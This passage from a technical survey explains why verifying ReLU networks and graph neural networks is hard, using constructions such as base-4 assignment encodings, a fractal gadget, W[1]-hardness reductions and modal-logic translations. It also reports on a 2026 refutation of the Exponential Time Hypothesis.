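In a network of width 1, each layer maps a number h to ReLU(ah + b). This map is monotone, and so is any composition of such maps, so the network computes a monotone function of its input x. Bournez and colleagues show that for a network of depth L, this function has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces, which an algorithm can compute layer by layer. In fact it has at most three, one sloped piece with a flat piece on either side, because ReLU can flatten part of a graph but cannot add a second nonzero slope. The inputs with output 0 form a single interval, and the algorithm only has to check whether it is empty.

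*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) proves that networks with d inputs need a width of at least d + 1 to approximate every continuous function, whether they use ReLU or any other continuous monotone activation function. A network with one input therefore needs a width of at least 2.

At width 2 the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. The function

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

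rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second. Applying it k times gives a zigzag with 2ᵏ pieces, which a network of width 2 and depth k can compute. Listing all the pieces is then hopeless for a network with a hundred layers. This defeats the algorithm for width 1, but it does not prove that width 2 is hard, because some other algorithm might avoid the list.

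### An assignment as one number

To encode a formula in a network with one input, Bournez and colleagues pack the values of all n variables into x. They write x in base 4 and use the digit 1 for true and the digit 3 for false. The assignment true, false, true becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is

1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64.

There are 2ⁿ such encodings, one for each assignment.

A ReLU network cannot extract binary digits, the obvious choice of encoding, because it computes a continuous function. The first binary digit is 0 for every number just below 1/2 and 1 at 1/2 itself, so a function that returns this digit must be discontinuous there. If all inputs had exactly n binary digits, a continuous function could rise from 0 to 1 between the largest encoding below 1/2 and 1/2 itself, but these are only 2⁻ⁿ apart, so the slope would have to grow exponentially with n.

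In base 4, encodings that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and encodings that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. The gap between the two groups has width 1/4 for every n, and a continuous function can use it to move from one digit to the other. One such function is

lead(x) = 3 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(8x − 4)),

which equals 1 up to x = 1/2, rises steadily across the gap and equals 3 from x = 3/4. The digits 0 and 2 would leave an equally wide gap, but choosing 1 and 3 keeps the digit 0 free to mark a missing digit.

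Once the network has the leading digit, it can delete that digit by computing 4x − lead(x). Starting from 29/64, repeating this step gives 13/16, then 1/4, then 0.

The formula for lead(x) needs only one neuron per layer. A second neuron can carry x along unchanged, since ReLU(x) = x when x is not negative. Bournez and colleagues use the same arrangement for every function in their construction. They write each one as nested minima and maxima of linear functions and compute it one layer at a time with

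min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b) and max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

A complicated function thus makes the network deeper, but the width stays at 2.

### Evaluating the clauses one after another

Besides x, the network stores a number p, which starts at 0 and records the clauses that fail. For each clause, the network does the following:

1. It replaces p by 3/4 + p/4. In base 4, this puts a new digit 3 in front of the digits of p and marks the clause as unsatisfied.
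2. It extracts the leading digit of x. If that digit makes one of the clause's literals true and p is at least 3/4, it subtracts 3/4 from p, which changes the new digit to 0.
3. It moves the leading digit of x to the end, by deleting the digit a and adding a·4⁻ⁿ.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has processed all n digits and x has its original value again.

The assignment v₁ = true, v₂ = false, v₃ = true falsifies the clause (not v₁ or v₂ or not v₃) and satisfies the clause (v₁ or v₂ or v₃).

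| Step | Leading digit | Does it make a literal true? | x afterwards | p afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open clause 1 | | | 29/64 | 3/4 |
| v₁ | 1 | no | 53/64 | 3/4 |
| v₂ | 3 | no | 23/64 | 3/4 |
| v₃ | 1 | no | 29/64 | 3/4 |
| Open clause 2 | | | 29/64 | 15/16 |
| v₁ | 1 | yes | 53/64 | 3/16 |
| v₂ | 3 | no | 23/64 | 3/16 |
| v₃ | 1 | yes | 29/64 | 3/16 |

The final value 3/16 is 0.03 in base 4. The digits after the point represent the clauses from last to first, so the 0 means clause 2 holds and the 3 means clause 1 fails. The output is 0 exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause.

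The last row of the table shows why step 2 has the condition on p. The variable v₃ also makes clause 2 true, but v₁ has already cleared the clause's digit. If the network computed ReLU(p − 3/4) again, it would turn 3/16 into 0 and erase the record that clause 1 failed.

The condition itself has to be a continuous function too. Let e be 1 if the current digit makes a literal true and 0 otherwise. On encodings, p always lies between 0 and 1/4 or between 3/4 and 1. The single number e/2 + p/16 then falls into one of three separate intervals:

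- from 0 to 1/16 if e = 0, where the new value should be p;
- from 1/2 to 33/64 if e = 1 and p ≤ 1/4, where it should also be p;
- from 35/64 to 9/16 if e = 1 and p ≥ 3/4, where it should be p − 3/4.

One continuous piecewise linear function can return the right value on all three intervals, and its values in the gaps do not matter.

The network stores only x, p and one intermediate value at a time, so width 3 is enough, and the depth is proportional to mn. Satisfiability is therefore NP-complete at width 3 if the inputs must be encodings. It is in NP because the n digits of x are a short certificate.

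With an extra stage that counts the 3s in p, the network can also output the number of clauses that the assignment fails. Counting the encodings with output 0 is then as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses. From this, Bournez and colleagues deduce that finding the smallest output over all encodings is NP-hard even when an error of δm is allowed, for any constant δ < 1/16.

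### The fractal gadget

A specification can require 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, but linear inequalities cannot limit x to 2ⁿ separate points. On the numbers in between, the clause network can give wrong answers. For example, the formula with one variable v and the two clauses "v" and "not v" is unsatisfiable. The input 3/8 is 0.12 in base 4, which has one digit too many. Its leading digit is 1, so v counts as true and the first clause holds. Moving this digit to the end gives 4 · 3/8 − 1 + 1/4 = 3/4. The leading digit of 3/4 is 3, so v counts as false and the second clause also holds. The network therefore outputs 0, although no assignment satisfies the formula.

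The network cannot solve this problem by converting every input into an encoding. A continuous function maps an interval either to another interval or to a single point, and the set of encodings contains no interval, so the conversion would give the same encoding for every x. Bournez and colleagues instead compute an error term that is 0 on the encodings, and they add it to the output. The error term comes from the function

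- F(x) = 4x − 1 for 1/4 ≤ x < 1/2,
- F(x) = 4x − 3 for 3/4 ≤ x ≤ 1,
- F(x) = 1 for all other x between 0 and 1.

F deletes the leading digit if it is 1 or 3 and returns 1 otherwise. Since F(1) = 1, a number that reaches 1 stays there. Applying F n times therefore gives 0 exactly when x is an encoding with n digits. For n = 3, the input 29/64 goes to 13/16, then 1/4, then 0. For n = 1, the input 3/8 goes to 1/2 rather than 0, so the error term shows that 3/8 is not a one-digit encoding.

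After two applications, the inputs mapped to 0 are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. Each further application replaces every one of these points with two nearby ones, and the points approach a fractal similar to the Cantor set, hence the name "fractal gadget". Because the pattern repeats at every scale, n copies of one small block can single out 2ⁿ points, and the width does not grow with n.

F jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/4 and at 3/4, so it still has to be made continuous. Bournez and colleagues replace each jump with a steep descent over a distance ε just before it. The resulting function fits in width 2, but applying it repeatedly now gives 0 at some additional inputs. For n = 2, one of them is x = 1/4 − ε/4, which lies on the descent. The first application maps it to 1/4, and the second maps 1/4 to 0. Bournez and colleagues prove that every additional zero lies within ε of an encoding with at most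 n digits.

A filter then makes these inputs harmless. It builds a new number from the first n digits of x and drops any others. If x is an encoding with fewer than n digits, the filter fills the missing places with 1s. For n = 2, it turns 1/4 into 5/16, the encoding of true, true. An additional zero very close to 1/4 therefore ends up very close to 5/16, and the clause stages process it almost like a genuine assignment.

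How close it has to be depends on how much the later stages magnify small differences. The filter can increase a distance by a factor of up to 2n, the clause stages by up to 4²ᵐⁿ, and the stage that counts failed clauses by a further factor that is exponential in m². Bournez and colleagues therefore set

ε = 4^−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2).

For two clauses and three variables, ε is 2⁻⁵². In general ε is exponentially small, but writing it takes only polynomially many bits, so the reduction still runs in polynomial time. With this ε, the deviation changes the final count by at most 1/16.

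The output of the whole network is the number of failed clauses plus the error term. If the formula is satisfiable, the encoding of a satisfying assignment gives 0. If it is unsatisfiable, every x between 0 and 1 gives at least 1/2, for one of three reasons:

- the error term alone is at least 1/2;
- the filter produces an exact encoding, and its assignment fails at least one clause;
- the filter produces a number so close to an encoding that the count is still at least 15/16.

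The network has to keep the error term while it evaluates the clauses, which requires a fourth neuron in every layer. Satisfiability is thus NP-complete at width 4 with a single real input between 0 and 1. It is NP-hard even to distinguish networks whose minimum output is 0 from those whose minimum output is at least 1/2.

### The open widths

| Width | x must be an encoding | x may be any number in [0, 1] |
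|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open |
| 4 or more | NP-complete | NP-complete |

At width 3, the construction has no neuron left to carry the error term past the clause stages. Using the error term as the starting value of p would save a neuron, but Bournez and colleagues report that this gives wrong results on some inputs in the steep descents. They do not know whether another construction avoids the problem. They conjecture that width 2 is NP-hard, but have neither a reduction nor an algorithm for it, even when all inputs are encodings.

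The proof that counting is hard does not extend to the whole interval either. The filter maps many inputs to the same assignment, so the number of inputs with output 0 no longer equals the number of satisfying assignments.

### Repeating one block

Some systems apply the same network repeatedly. A neural controller, for example, acts on a machine, observes the new state and acts again. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a ReLU block of width 4 with four inputs and four outputs, all between 0 and 1, whose output becomes its next input. Linear inequalities describe a starting region and a target region. The problem is to decide whether some point in the starting region reaches the target region within T steps.

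The answer depends on how the instance states the bound T. A bound of one million takes a million symbols in unary notation, which is a row of strokes, but only 20 digits in binary. Bournez and colleagues prove that the problem is

- NP-complete if T is in unary,
- NEXPTIME-complete if T is in binary,
- undecidable if there is no bound.

If T is written in unary, an algorithm can write out T copies of the block as a feedforward network of width 4. This network is only polynomially larger than the instance, so the certificates for feedforward networks still work. If T is written in binary, the network would be exponentially deep. A nondeterministic machine can still guess a starting point with exponentially many digits and run the block for exponentially many steps, so the problem is in NEXPTIME.

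The hardness proofs use Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has finitely many states and a head that moves along an unlimited tape of symbols. In each step it reads the symbol under the head, writes a new one, changes its state and moves the head one place.

The new block stores the tape to the left of the head in its first number, and the state and the rest of the tape in its second, again in base 4 with the digits 1 and 3. Its third number is working space for computing one step of the Turing machine. When the head moves right, a digit is removed from the tape part of the second number and becomes the leading digit of the first. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm had already shown in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks* (2025) that width 3 is enough to compute one step of any Turing machine when the input is a valid encoding.

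The fourth number rules out starting points that don't encode anything. Before each step, the block computes an error that is 0 if the leading digits are 1 or 3 and the state is valid, and positive otherwise. It then replaces the fourth number with the larger of its old value and this error, so the number stays positive after a violation. In the target region, the fourth number is 0 and the machine is in its accepting state.

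For instance, if the first number is 1/3, which is 0.111… in base 4, it encodes a tape of 1s and never causes an error. If it is 1/8, which is 0.02 in base 4, the leading digit is 0 and the error is 1/2. The fourth number then rises to 1/2 in the first step, and the run can no longer reach the target, whatever the block does with the other three numbers. An invalid digit that the head never reaches causes no error, but it also cannot affect the run, so replacing it with a 1 would not change the result.

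The fractal gadget would not work here because it accepts slightly wrong inputs, and each shift of the digits multiplies the error by 4. For a 3-SAT formula, the number of shifts is known in advance, so ε can be chosen small enough to compensate. But a fixed block that runs for exponentially many steps, or without limit, needs an exact simulation.

The undecidability result follows from the halting problem, since no algorithm can decide whether a given Turing machine ever stops. The result holds even if the starting region is a single point. A universal Turing machine can run any other machine whose description is on its tape. The block for a universal machine is a single network of width 4, with fixed weights and depth, and no algorithm can decide for every given starting point whether the target is reachable.

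All of these blocks magnify differences, since deleting a digit multiplies the rest of the number by 4. Some training methods prevent this by ensuring that a block never moves two points further apart. Bournez and colleagues believe that blocks restricted in this way avoid the NEXPTIME-hard and undecidable cases, but they have not proved it.

### Smooth activation functions at width 6

For networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, exact satisfiability leads to the open questions about the exponential function described in the previous section. Bournez and colleagues therefore consider robust verification, which allows a tolerance δ > 0. The correct answer is

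- yes, if some allowed input gives an output within distance δ of the target region;
- no, if every allowed input gives an output more than 2δ away from it.

Problems of this kind are called promise problems because the algorithm may assume that one of the two cases applies. The range between δ and 2δ is the promise gap. Suppose the target is an output of at least 0.9 and δ is 0.01. The answer must be yes if some allowed input gives at least 0.89, and no if every allowed input gives less than 0.88. If the largest output lies in between, either answer is acceptable.

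Bournez and colleagues prove that robust verification is NP-complete at width 6 for a large class of activation functions. The function must be continuous, non-polynomial, and continuously differentiable near some point where its derivative is nonzero. Its values and a bound on its slope must also be computable in polynomial time. Tanh, the sigmoid function and GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, meet these conditions.

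The proof imitates the ReLU block of width 4, in which each layer changes one of the four numbers and carries the other three along. A ReLU neuron carries a nonnegative number exactly, because ReLU(x) = x for x ≥ 0. A smooth neuron can only approximate this, by using a small, nearly straight part of its curve. For tanh, tanh(hx)/h is close to x when h is small. With h = 0.01 and x = 0.5, it gives about 0.499996. Four neurons carry the four numbers, and two more approximate the ReLU operation that changes one of them, for a total of six.

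Each layer adds a small error that later layers can magnify, but if the number of layers is polynomial, polynomially many bits of precision keep the total error below δ/4. This is too small to cross the promise gap, so the imitation has the same answer as the original. The argument also covers repeated blocks if T is written in unary. If T is written in binary, the required precision would be doubly exponential in the size of the instance, and it is open whether the problem is then NEXPTIME-hard.

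## Few inputs, few layers and few neurons

Bournez and colleagues proved that satisfiability is NP-complete even for networks with a single input and width 4, if they may be arbitrarily deep. If a network has few inputs and few layers, the problem can be solved in polynomial time even when the layers are wide, because most activation patterns of such a network never occur.

### One linear program per cell

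In a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, each neuron changes state where its weighted sum is 0. These points form a hyperplane, which is a line if d = 2 and a plane if d = 3. The n hyperplanes cut the input space into cells. No neuron changes state inside a cell, so the network is linear there, and solving one linear program shows whether the cell contains a satisfying input.

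For n = 10 and d = 2, we can bound the number of cells by drawing the ten lines one after another. The k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines, which split it into at most k pieces. Each piece divides one existing cell in two. The plane starts as one cell, so the ten lines produce at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 cells. Ten neurons have 1,024 activation patterns, so at least 968 are impossible.

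In general, n hyperplanes in d dimensions create at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

cells, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n hyperplanes. For fixed d this is O(nᵈ). A thousand neurons with two inputs give at most 500,501 cells, but with ten inputs the bound exceeds 10²³.

An algorithm also has to find the cells without trying all 2ⁿ patterns. It can add the neurons one at a time and keep a list of the cells so far. For each cell, two linear programs find the largest and smallest values of the new neuron's weighted sum. If these have opposite signs, the new hyperplane splits the cell.

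In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry use a known enumeration algorithm to prove that verifying a network with one hidden layer takes time polynomial in the number of neurons, if everything else is fixed. The time is exponential in the number of inputs, so the theorem does not contradict the reduction from 3-SAT.

Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks. Such a network computes a list of linear functions, takes the minimum over each of several groups of them, and outputs the maximum of these minima. It has more than one hidden layer, but the order of the linear functions by size determines which one it outputs. The relevant hyperplanes are therefore those where two of the functions are equal. Ten linear functions of two inputs give 45 lines and at most 1,036 cells. However, the network must list every linear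 function explicitly, so rewriting an ordinary deep network in this form can make it exponentially larger.

To find the largest output on a box, one can check corner points instead of solving the linear programs, because a function that is linear on each cell reaches its maximum at a corner of some cell. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) does this for networks with three inputs and 32 ReLU neurons. Every corner is the intersection of three planes from the 32 neurons and the six faces of the box. There are C(38, 3) = 8,436 such triples, few enough to check them all.

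A small region of allowed inputs might seem to help too, since fewer hyperplanes pass through it. In their 2024 paper, Froese and colleagues show that with many inputs the problem stays hard however small the region is. They start from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights. Deciding whether some division of the nodes into two groups gives the edges between the groups a positive total weight is NP-complete. The network has one input per node and computes

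Σ wᵢⱼ · [ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)] = Σ wᵢⱼ · |xᵢ − xⱼ|

where the sum runs over the edges and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between i and j. Setting the inputs of one group to 1 and those of the other to 0 gives the total weight between the groups. Every other output is a sum of such totals with nonnegative coefficients, so the network has a positive output exactly if some division has a positive total.

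This network has no biases, so halving an input halves the output. If any input gives a positive output, then so do inputs arbitrarily close to the origin. Adding biases can move the origin's role to the centre of any region. Verification with one hidden layer and one output is therefore coNP-hard on every region that contains a ball, such as the box in a robustness question with a tiny ε.

### Several layers

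With a second hidden layer, the boundaries between cells can bend where they cross from one first-layer cell to another. Within each first-layer cell, the inputs to a second-layer neuron are linear in x, so the neuron's boundary there is part of a hyperplane. The linear functions differ from cell to cell, so the hyperplane can change.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that enumerates the cells layer by layer. For each cell, it stores the inequalities that bound the cell and the linear function that the network computes there. The next layer cuts every stored cell into O(nᵈ) smaller ones. With d inputs and L hidden layers of at most n neurons each, the number of cells is therefore O(n^(Ld)), and verification takes n^(Ld) · poly(N) time, where N is the instance size in bits. This is polynomial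 if L and d are both constants.

A network with two inputs and three hidden layers of ten neurons has at most 56³ = 175,616 cells, compared with about a billion possible activation patterns. With thirty such layers, the bound is about 10⁵², so the method depends on the network being shallow.

Even with one input, the method is inefficient if the depth is unbounded, because the zigzag function in the previous section has 2ᵏ linear pieces at depth k.

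Froese and colleagues give another proof of NP-hardness with one input. Their network has wide layers, so it can extract digits in a large base. They start from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with n variables has a satisfying assignment with exactly k true variables. The input x is a number with k digits in base n, and each digit is the index of a true variable. For example, with ten variables z₀, …, z₉ and k = 3, the input 472 makes z₄, z₇ and z₂ true.

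The first hidden layer finds the leading digit by adding nine steps, located at a = 100, 200, …, 900. Each step has the form

ReLU(2(x − a) + 1) − ReLU(2(x − a)),

which is 0 up to a − 1/2 and 1 from a onwards. For x = 472, four steps equal 1, so the digit is 4. The network subtracts 400, and the second layer reads the 7 from 72 in the same way. After k layers, a constant number of further layers evaluate the formula.

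Fractional inputs can produce wrong digits. For x = 399.7, the step at 400 returns 0.4, so the digit comes out as 3.4. These errors are harmless because the layers that evaluate the formula never give a positive output when no suitable assignment exists, whatever real numbers they receive. This proof therefore needs no counterpart to the fractal gadget.

### W[1]-hardness and the number of inputs

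The running time nᵈ is polynomial for each fixed d, but the exponent grows with every extra input. In parameterised complexity, a problem is fixed-parameter tractable for the parameter d if an algorithm solves it in time f(d) · poly(N). The function f may grow very fast, but the power of N must not depend on d. For N = 1,000 and d = 10, Nᵈ is 10³⁰, whereas 2ᵈ · N is about a million.

Satisfiability is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of ReLU neurons, since k neurons require at most 2ᵏ linear programs. The 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues gave some reason to hope that the same holds for the number of inputs. It concerns whether a ReLU layer is injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same output. A layer is not injective exactly if, in some cell, the weight vectors of the active neurons do not span all d dimensions. Checking every cell of a layer with m neurons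 takes time proportional to mᵈ, up to polynomial factors.

Their algorithm instead looks for a bad cell by choosing active neurons one by one. At each step it finds at most d + 1 neurons, at least one of which must be active in that cell, and tries each of them. Every choice adds a dimension to the span, so the search has at most about (d + 1)ᵈ branches. For three inputs and 1,000 neurons, (d + 1)ᵈ is 64, while mᵈ is a billion.

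The earlier paper left open whether satisfiability with one hidden layer has a similar algorithm. The 2025 paper shows that it probably does not, by proving that the problem is W[1]-hard. A typical problem in W[1], a class of parameterised problems, is Clique, where the task is to decide whether a graph contains k nodes that are all connected to one another. Trying every set of k nodes takes about nᵏ steps, and no one knows an algorithm that is fixed-parameter tractable in k.

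A problem is W[1]-hard if every problem in W[1] reduces to it with the new parameter bounded by a function of the old one. If a W[1]-hard problem could be solved in time f(d) · poly(N), every problem in W[1] would be fixed-parameter tractable. Researchers believe that this is impossible, an assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP. W[1]-hardness does not rule out running times such as N^√d, whose exponent still grows with d.

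The reduction from 3-SAT cannot prove W[1]-hardness, because the number of network inputs grows with the formula. Froese and colleagues instead reduce from a version of Clique in which each node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. Their network has one input per colour. They assign each node a whole number, and setting an input to a node's number selects that node.

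For a node with number a, three hidden neurons compute a spike

ReLU(8(x − a) + 1) − ReLU(16(x − a)) + ReLU(8(x − a) − 1),

where x is the input for the node's colour. The spike is 1 at x = a and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8. For an edge between nodes with numbers a and b, three more neurons compute a similar spike that depends on the sum of the two inputs. It is 1 where the sum equals a + b and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/4.

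Suppose the red nodes are numbered 1 and 2, the green nodes 4 and 8, and the blue nodes 13 and 21. If nodes 1, 8 and 13 form a clique, its edges have spikes at the sums 9, 14 and 21. The input (1, 8, 13) then hits three node spikes and three edge spikes, so the output is 6.

The numbering matters because the network uses only the sums of node numbers. If the red nodes were 1 and 2 and the green nodes 3 and 4, an edge between 1 and 4 would create a spike at 5, which is also the sum of the unconnected nodes 2 and 3. The construction therefore numbers the nodes so that every pair has a different sum.

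With k colours, the output is at most k + k(k − 1)/2, and some input reaches this value if and only if the graph has the required clique. Otherwise at least one spike is missing at every input, so the output is at least 1 lower. Since the network has k inputs, an algorithm for satisfiability with running time f(d) · poly(N) would give one for Clique with running time f(k) · poly(N). This holds even for sparse networks with short weights, because each hidden neuron in the construction is connected to at most two inputs and its weights are short.

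The 2025 paper also shows that satisfiability with L hidden layers is W[L]-hard. Each of the classes W[1], W[2] and so on contains the one before it, and researchers believe that each is strictly larger. With only one input and the depth as the parameter, the problem is hard for all of these classes. Under the usual assumptions, the exponent in n^(Ld) must therefore depend on both L and d.

### Lower bounds after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

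W[1]-hardness does not rule out running times far below nᵈ, such as n^√d. For n = 1,000 and d = 16, nᵈ is 10⁴⁸ and n^√d is 10¹². Froese and colleagues had closed most of this gap by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that no algorithm finds cliques of size k in time f(k) · n^o(k). The reduction extends this bound to networks, and Froese and colleagues concluded that enumerating the cells is essentially optimal.

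That conclusion lost its support with the refutation of October 2026. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that OpenAI's algorithm decides formulas with n variables and a fixed clause length in time 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)), up to polynomial factors. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a second refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. As Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, points out, a refutation makes the premise of every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis false. For ReLU networks, these include the claims that

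- satisfiability at a fixed depth takes more than f(d) · N^o(d) time;
- satisfiability with one input takes more than f(L) · N^o(L) time;
- no algorithm replaces the exponent Ld by something like L + d;
- deciding whether a layer with m neurons is injective takes more than 2^o(m + d) time.

All four may still be true, since, as Fortnow stresses, the consequences of a false hypothesis need not be false. The new algorithms also do not improve on cell enumeration, which is already polynomial when L and d are fixed. For large d, one could try to translate the network into a 3-SAT formula, but the formula would have to describe the network's arithmetic bit by bit. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem because the translation into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating networks would probably have the same problem.

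The NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness results still hold, since their reductions do not use the hypothesis. W[1]-hardness rules out fixed-parameter tractability only if W[1] contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable. The hypothesis implied this assumption, so the refutation removes one argument for the assumption but does not disprove it. A running time such as N^√d for networks with one hidden layer is now an open possibility.

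None of this is likely to speed up verification programs soon. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is a plain exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the standard method of practical SAT solvers.

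### Depth, width and input dimension together

In the table, a "bounded" quantity is at most a fixed constant, while the rest of the instance may grow. "Either" means the result is the same whether or not the number of inputs is bounded.

| Depth | Width | Inputs | Satisfiability | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bounded | bounded | either | polynomial time | constant number of activation patterns |
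| bounded | unbounded | bounded | polynomial time | at most O(n^(Ld)) cells |
| bounded | unbounded | unbounded | NP-complete | hard with one hidden layer |
| unbounded | bounded, at least 4 | either | NP-complete | hard with one input |
| unbounded | unbounded | either | NP-complete | hard with one input |

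## Why graph neural networks are PSPACE-hard to check

If the matrices A and R are zero in every round, a GNN computes the new value of each node v from its old value alone, as new(v) = α(C · old(v) + b). This is a layer of a feedforward network applied to the node's colours. Satisfiability is therefore NP-hard for GNNs, as it is for feedforward networks. The reduction from 3-SAT is simpler for GNNs because a node either has a colour or lacks it, so there are no fractional inputs to exclude.

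Benedikt and colleagues use one colour per variable and two rounds with truncated ReLU, written here as trunc. For each clause, the first round computes trunc(s), where s is the sum of the clause's three literals. This is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 otherwise. For m clauses, the second round adds up the clause values, subtracts m − 1 and truncates again, so the result is 1 only if every clause holds. In the earlier example

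(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃)

a node with colours 1 and 2 satisfies both clauses and gets trunc(2 − 1) = 1. A node with colour 1 alone fails the second clause and gets trunc(1 − 1) = 0.

A graph with a single node is enough to satisfy this GNN, so the proof needs no edges. Edges make the problem harder because each node can hold a different truth assignment, and a GNN can compare the assignments of neighbouring nodes. The proof that this makes satisfiability PSPACE-hard uses modal logic.

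### Modal logic K

Modal logic began as the logic of necessity and possibility, but its formulas can also describe a node in a coloured graph. The basic system is called K. Its formulas start from the colours and combine them with "not", "and", "or" and two modalities:

- ◇φ ("diamond φ") holds at a node if some neighbour satisfies φ;
- □φ ("box φ") holds at a node if all neighbours satisfy φ.

The neighbours of a node are the nodes it points to. The box can be defined from the diamond, since □φ means the same as ¬◇¬φ. At a node without neighbours, □φ is true and ◇φ is false, whatever φ is.

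Modalities can be nested. In a social network where an edge means "follows" and some people are red, □◇red holds for a person if everyone they follow follows somebody red. The formula ◇□red holds for a person if they follow somebody who follows only red people. The modal depth of a formula is the largest number of modalities nested inside one another. It is 2 for both of these formulas and 1 for ◇red ∧ □blue, where neither modality is inside the other.

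K-satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a given formula holds at some node of some graph.

### From formulas to GNNs

To translate a formula into a GNN, we give each subformula its own entry in every node's vector. The entry should be 1 at the nodes where the subformula holds and 0 elsewhere. If a and b are the entries for φ and ψ, truncated ReLU computes the entries for larger formulas as follows.

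| Formula | Entry at node v |
|---|---|
| ¬φ | trunc(1 − a) |
| φ ∧ ψ | trunc(a + b − 1) |
| φ ∨ ψ | trunc(a + b) |
| ◇φ | trunc(sum of a over the neighbours of v) |

Only the last row uses the neighbours. Its sum counts the neighbours that satisfy φ, but ◇φ requires only one, so truncation caps the entry at 1. Without truncation, a node with two such neighbours would have the entry 2 for ◇φ. If ψ were false at that node, the rule for "and" would then give ◇φ ∧ ψ the entry 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, as if both parts were true.

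Take the formula

◇(p ∧ ¬◇p)

which means that some neighbour has colour p but has no neighbour with colour p itself. The table evaluates it on the three-node graph from the introduction to GNNs, with colour p at v and w. The GNN needs four rounds.

| Node | Points to | p | Round 1: ◇p | Round 2: ¬◇p | Round 3: p ∧ ¬◇p | Round 4: ◇(p ∧ ¬◇p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | v, w | 0 | trunc(2) = 1 | 0 | trunc(−1) = 0 | trunc(0 + 1) = 1 |
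| v | w | 1 | trunc(1) = 1 | 0 | trunc(0) = 0 | trunc(1) = 1 |
| w | u | 1 | trunc(0) = 0 | 1 | trunc(1) = 1 | trunc(0) = 0 |

The GNN accepts nodes u and v. Both point to w, which has colour p and points only to u, which does not have colour p. Rounds 1 and 4 collect messages, while rounds 2 and 3 work on each node separately. The GNN uses weight 1 to copy entries from round to round if they are used later, such as p in round 3.

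For a formula with S subformulas and n colours, Benedikt and colleagues build a GNN with S + 1 rounds and vectors of length S + n, so the translation takes polynomial time. For formulas of K, all weights and biases are −1, 0 or 1, and every value at every node is 0 or 1, so if the GNN is hard to check, the reason is not long numbers.

### The link to graded modal logic

The idea of using one entry per subformula comes from *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020). The paper translates graded modal logic, which extends K with statements of the form "at least N neighbours satisfy φ". The entry for such a statement is trunc(s − N + 1), where s is the neighbour sum. For N = 3, a node with two suitable neighbours gets trunc(0) = 0 and a node with three gets trunc(1) = 1. The GNNs use the same weights in every round and recompute all entries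 each time. The entries become correct in order, from the innermost subformulas outwards.

Barceló and colleagues also prove a converse. If a GNN without global readout computes a property that first-order logic can express, then graded modal logic can express it too. First-order logic here uses "for all" and "there exists" to make statements about the graph's nodes. The converse holds for any aggregation and activation functions, because it depends only on messages travelling along edges. For example, no such GNN can decide whether the graph contains an isolated node, because an isolated node cannot send messages to any other node.

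The restriction to first-order properties excludes many GNNs. In one round, a GNN can test whether a node has more red neighbours than blue by giving red neighbours weight 1 and blue ones weight −1. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives the similar example of having twice as many neighbours of one kind as of another. No first-order formula can compare two unlimited counts like these. Schwarzentruber shows this with pairs of graphs, one containing a node with r red and r blue neighbours and the other a node with r red and r + 1 blue neighbours. A formula with r nested quantifiers can refer to at most r nodes at a time, which is too few to distinguish the two graphs.

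The theorem therefore describes which properties GNNs can express but does not give an algorithm for checking them. For an arbitrary GNN, we do not know whether its property is first-order, and even if it is, the converse does not give a way to find the formula. A hardness proof, however, needs only the direction from formulas to GNNs.

Barceló and colleagues work with undirected graphs in which every node has exactly one colour. They also show that GNNs with global readout can express every property in the two-variable fragment of first-order logic with counting (FOC₂ or C²), such as "this node is red, and some node not connected to it has at least two blue neighbours". They left open whether C² covers every first-order property that such GNNs can express. *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (Funk and Kojelis, 2026) shows that it does not, even for GNNs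 that use only sums, both for neighbours and for the readout. An earlier proof by Hauke and Wałęga needed aggregation functions designed for the purpose.

### Quantified Boolean formulas

A quantified Boolean formula puts "for all" (∀) or "there exists" (∃) in front of every variable of a propositional formula. For example,

∀p ∃q (p ↔ q)

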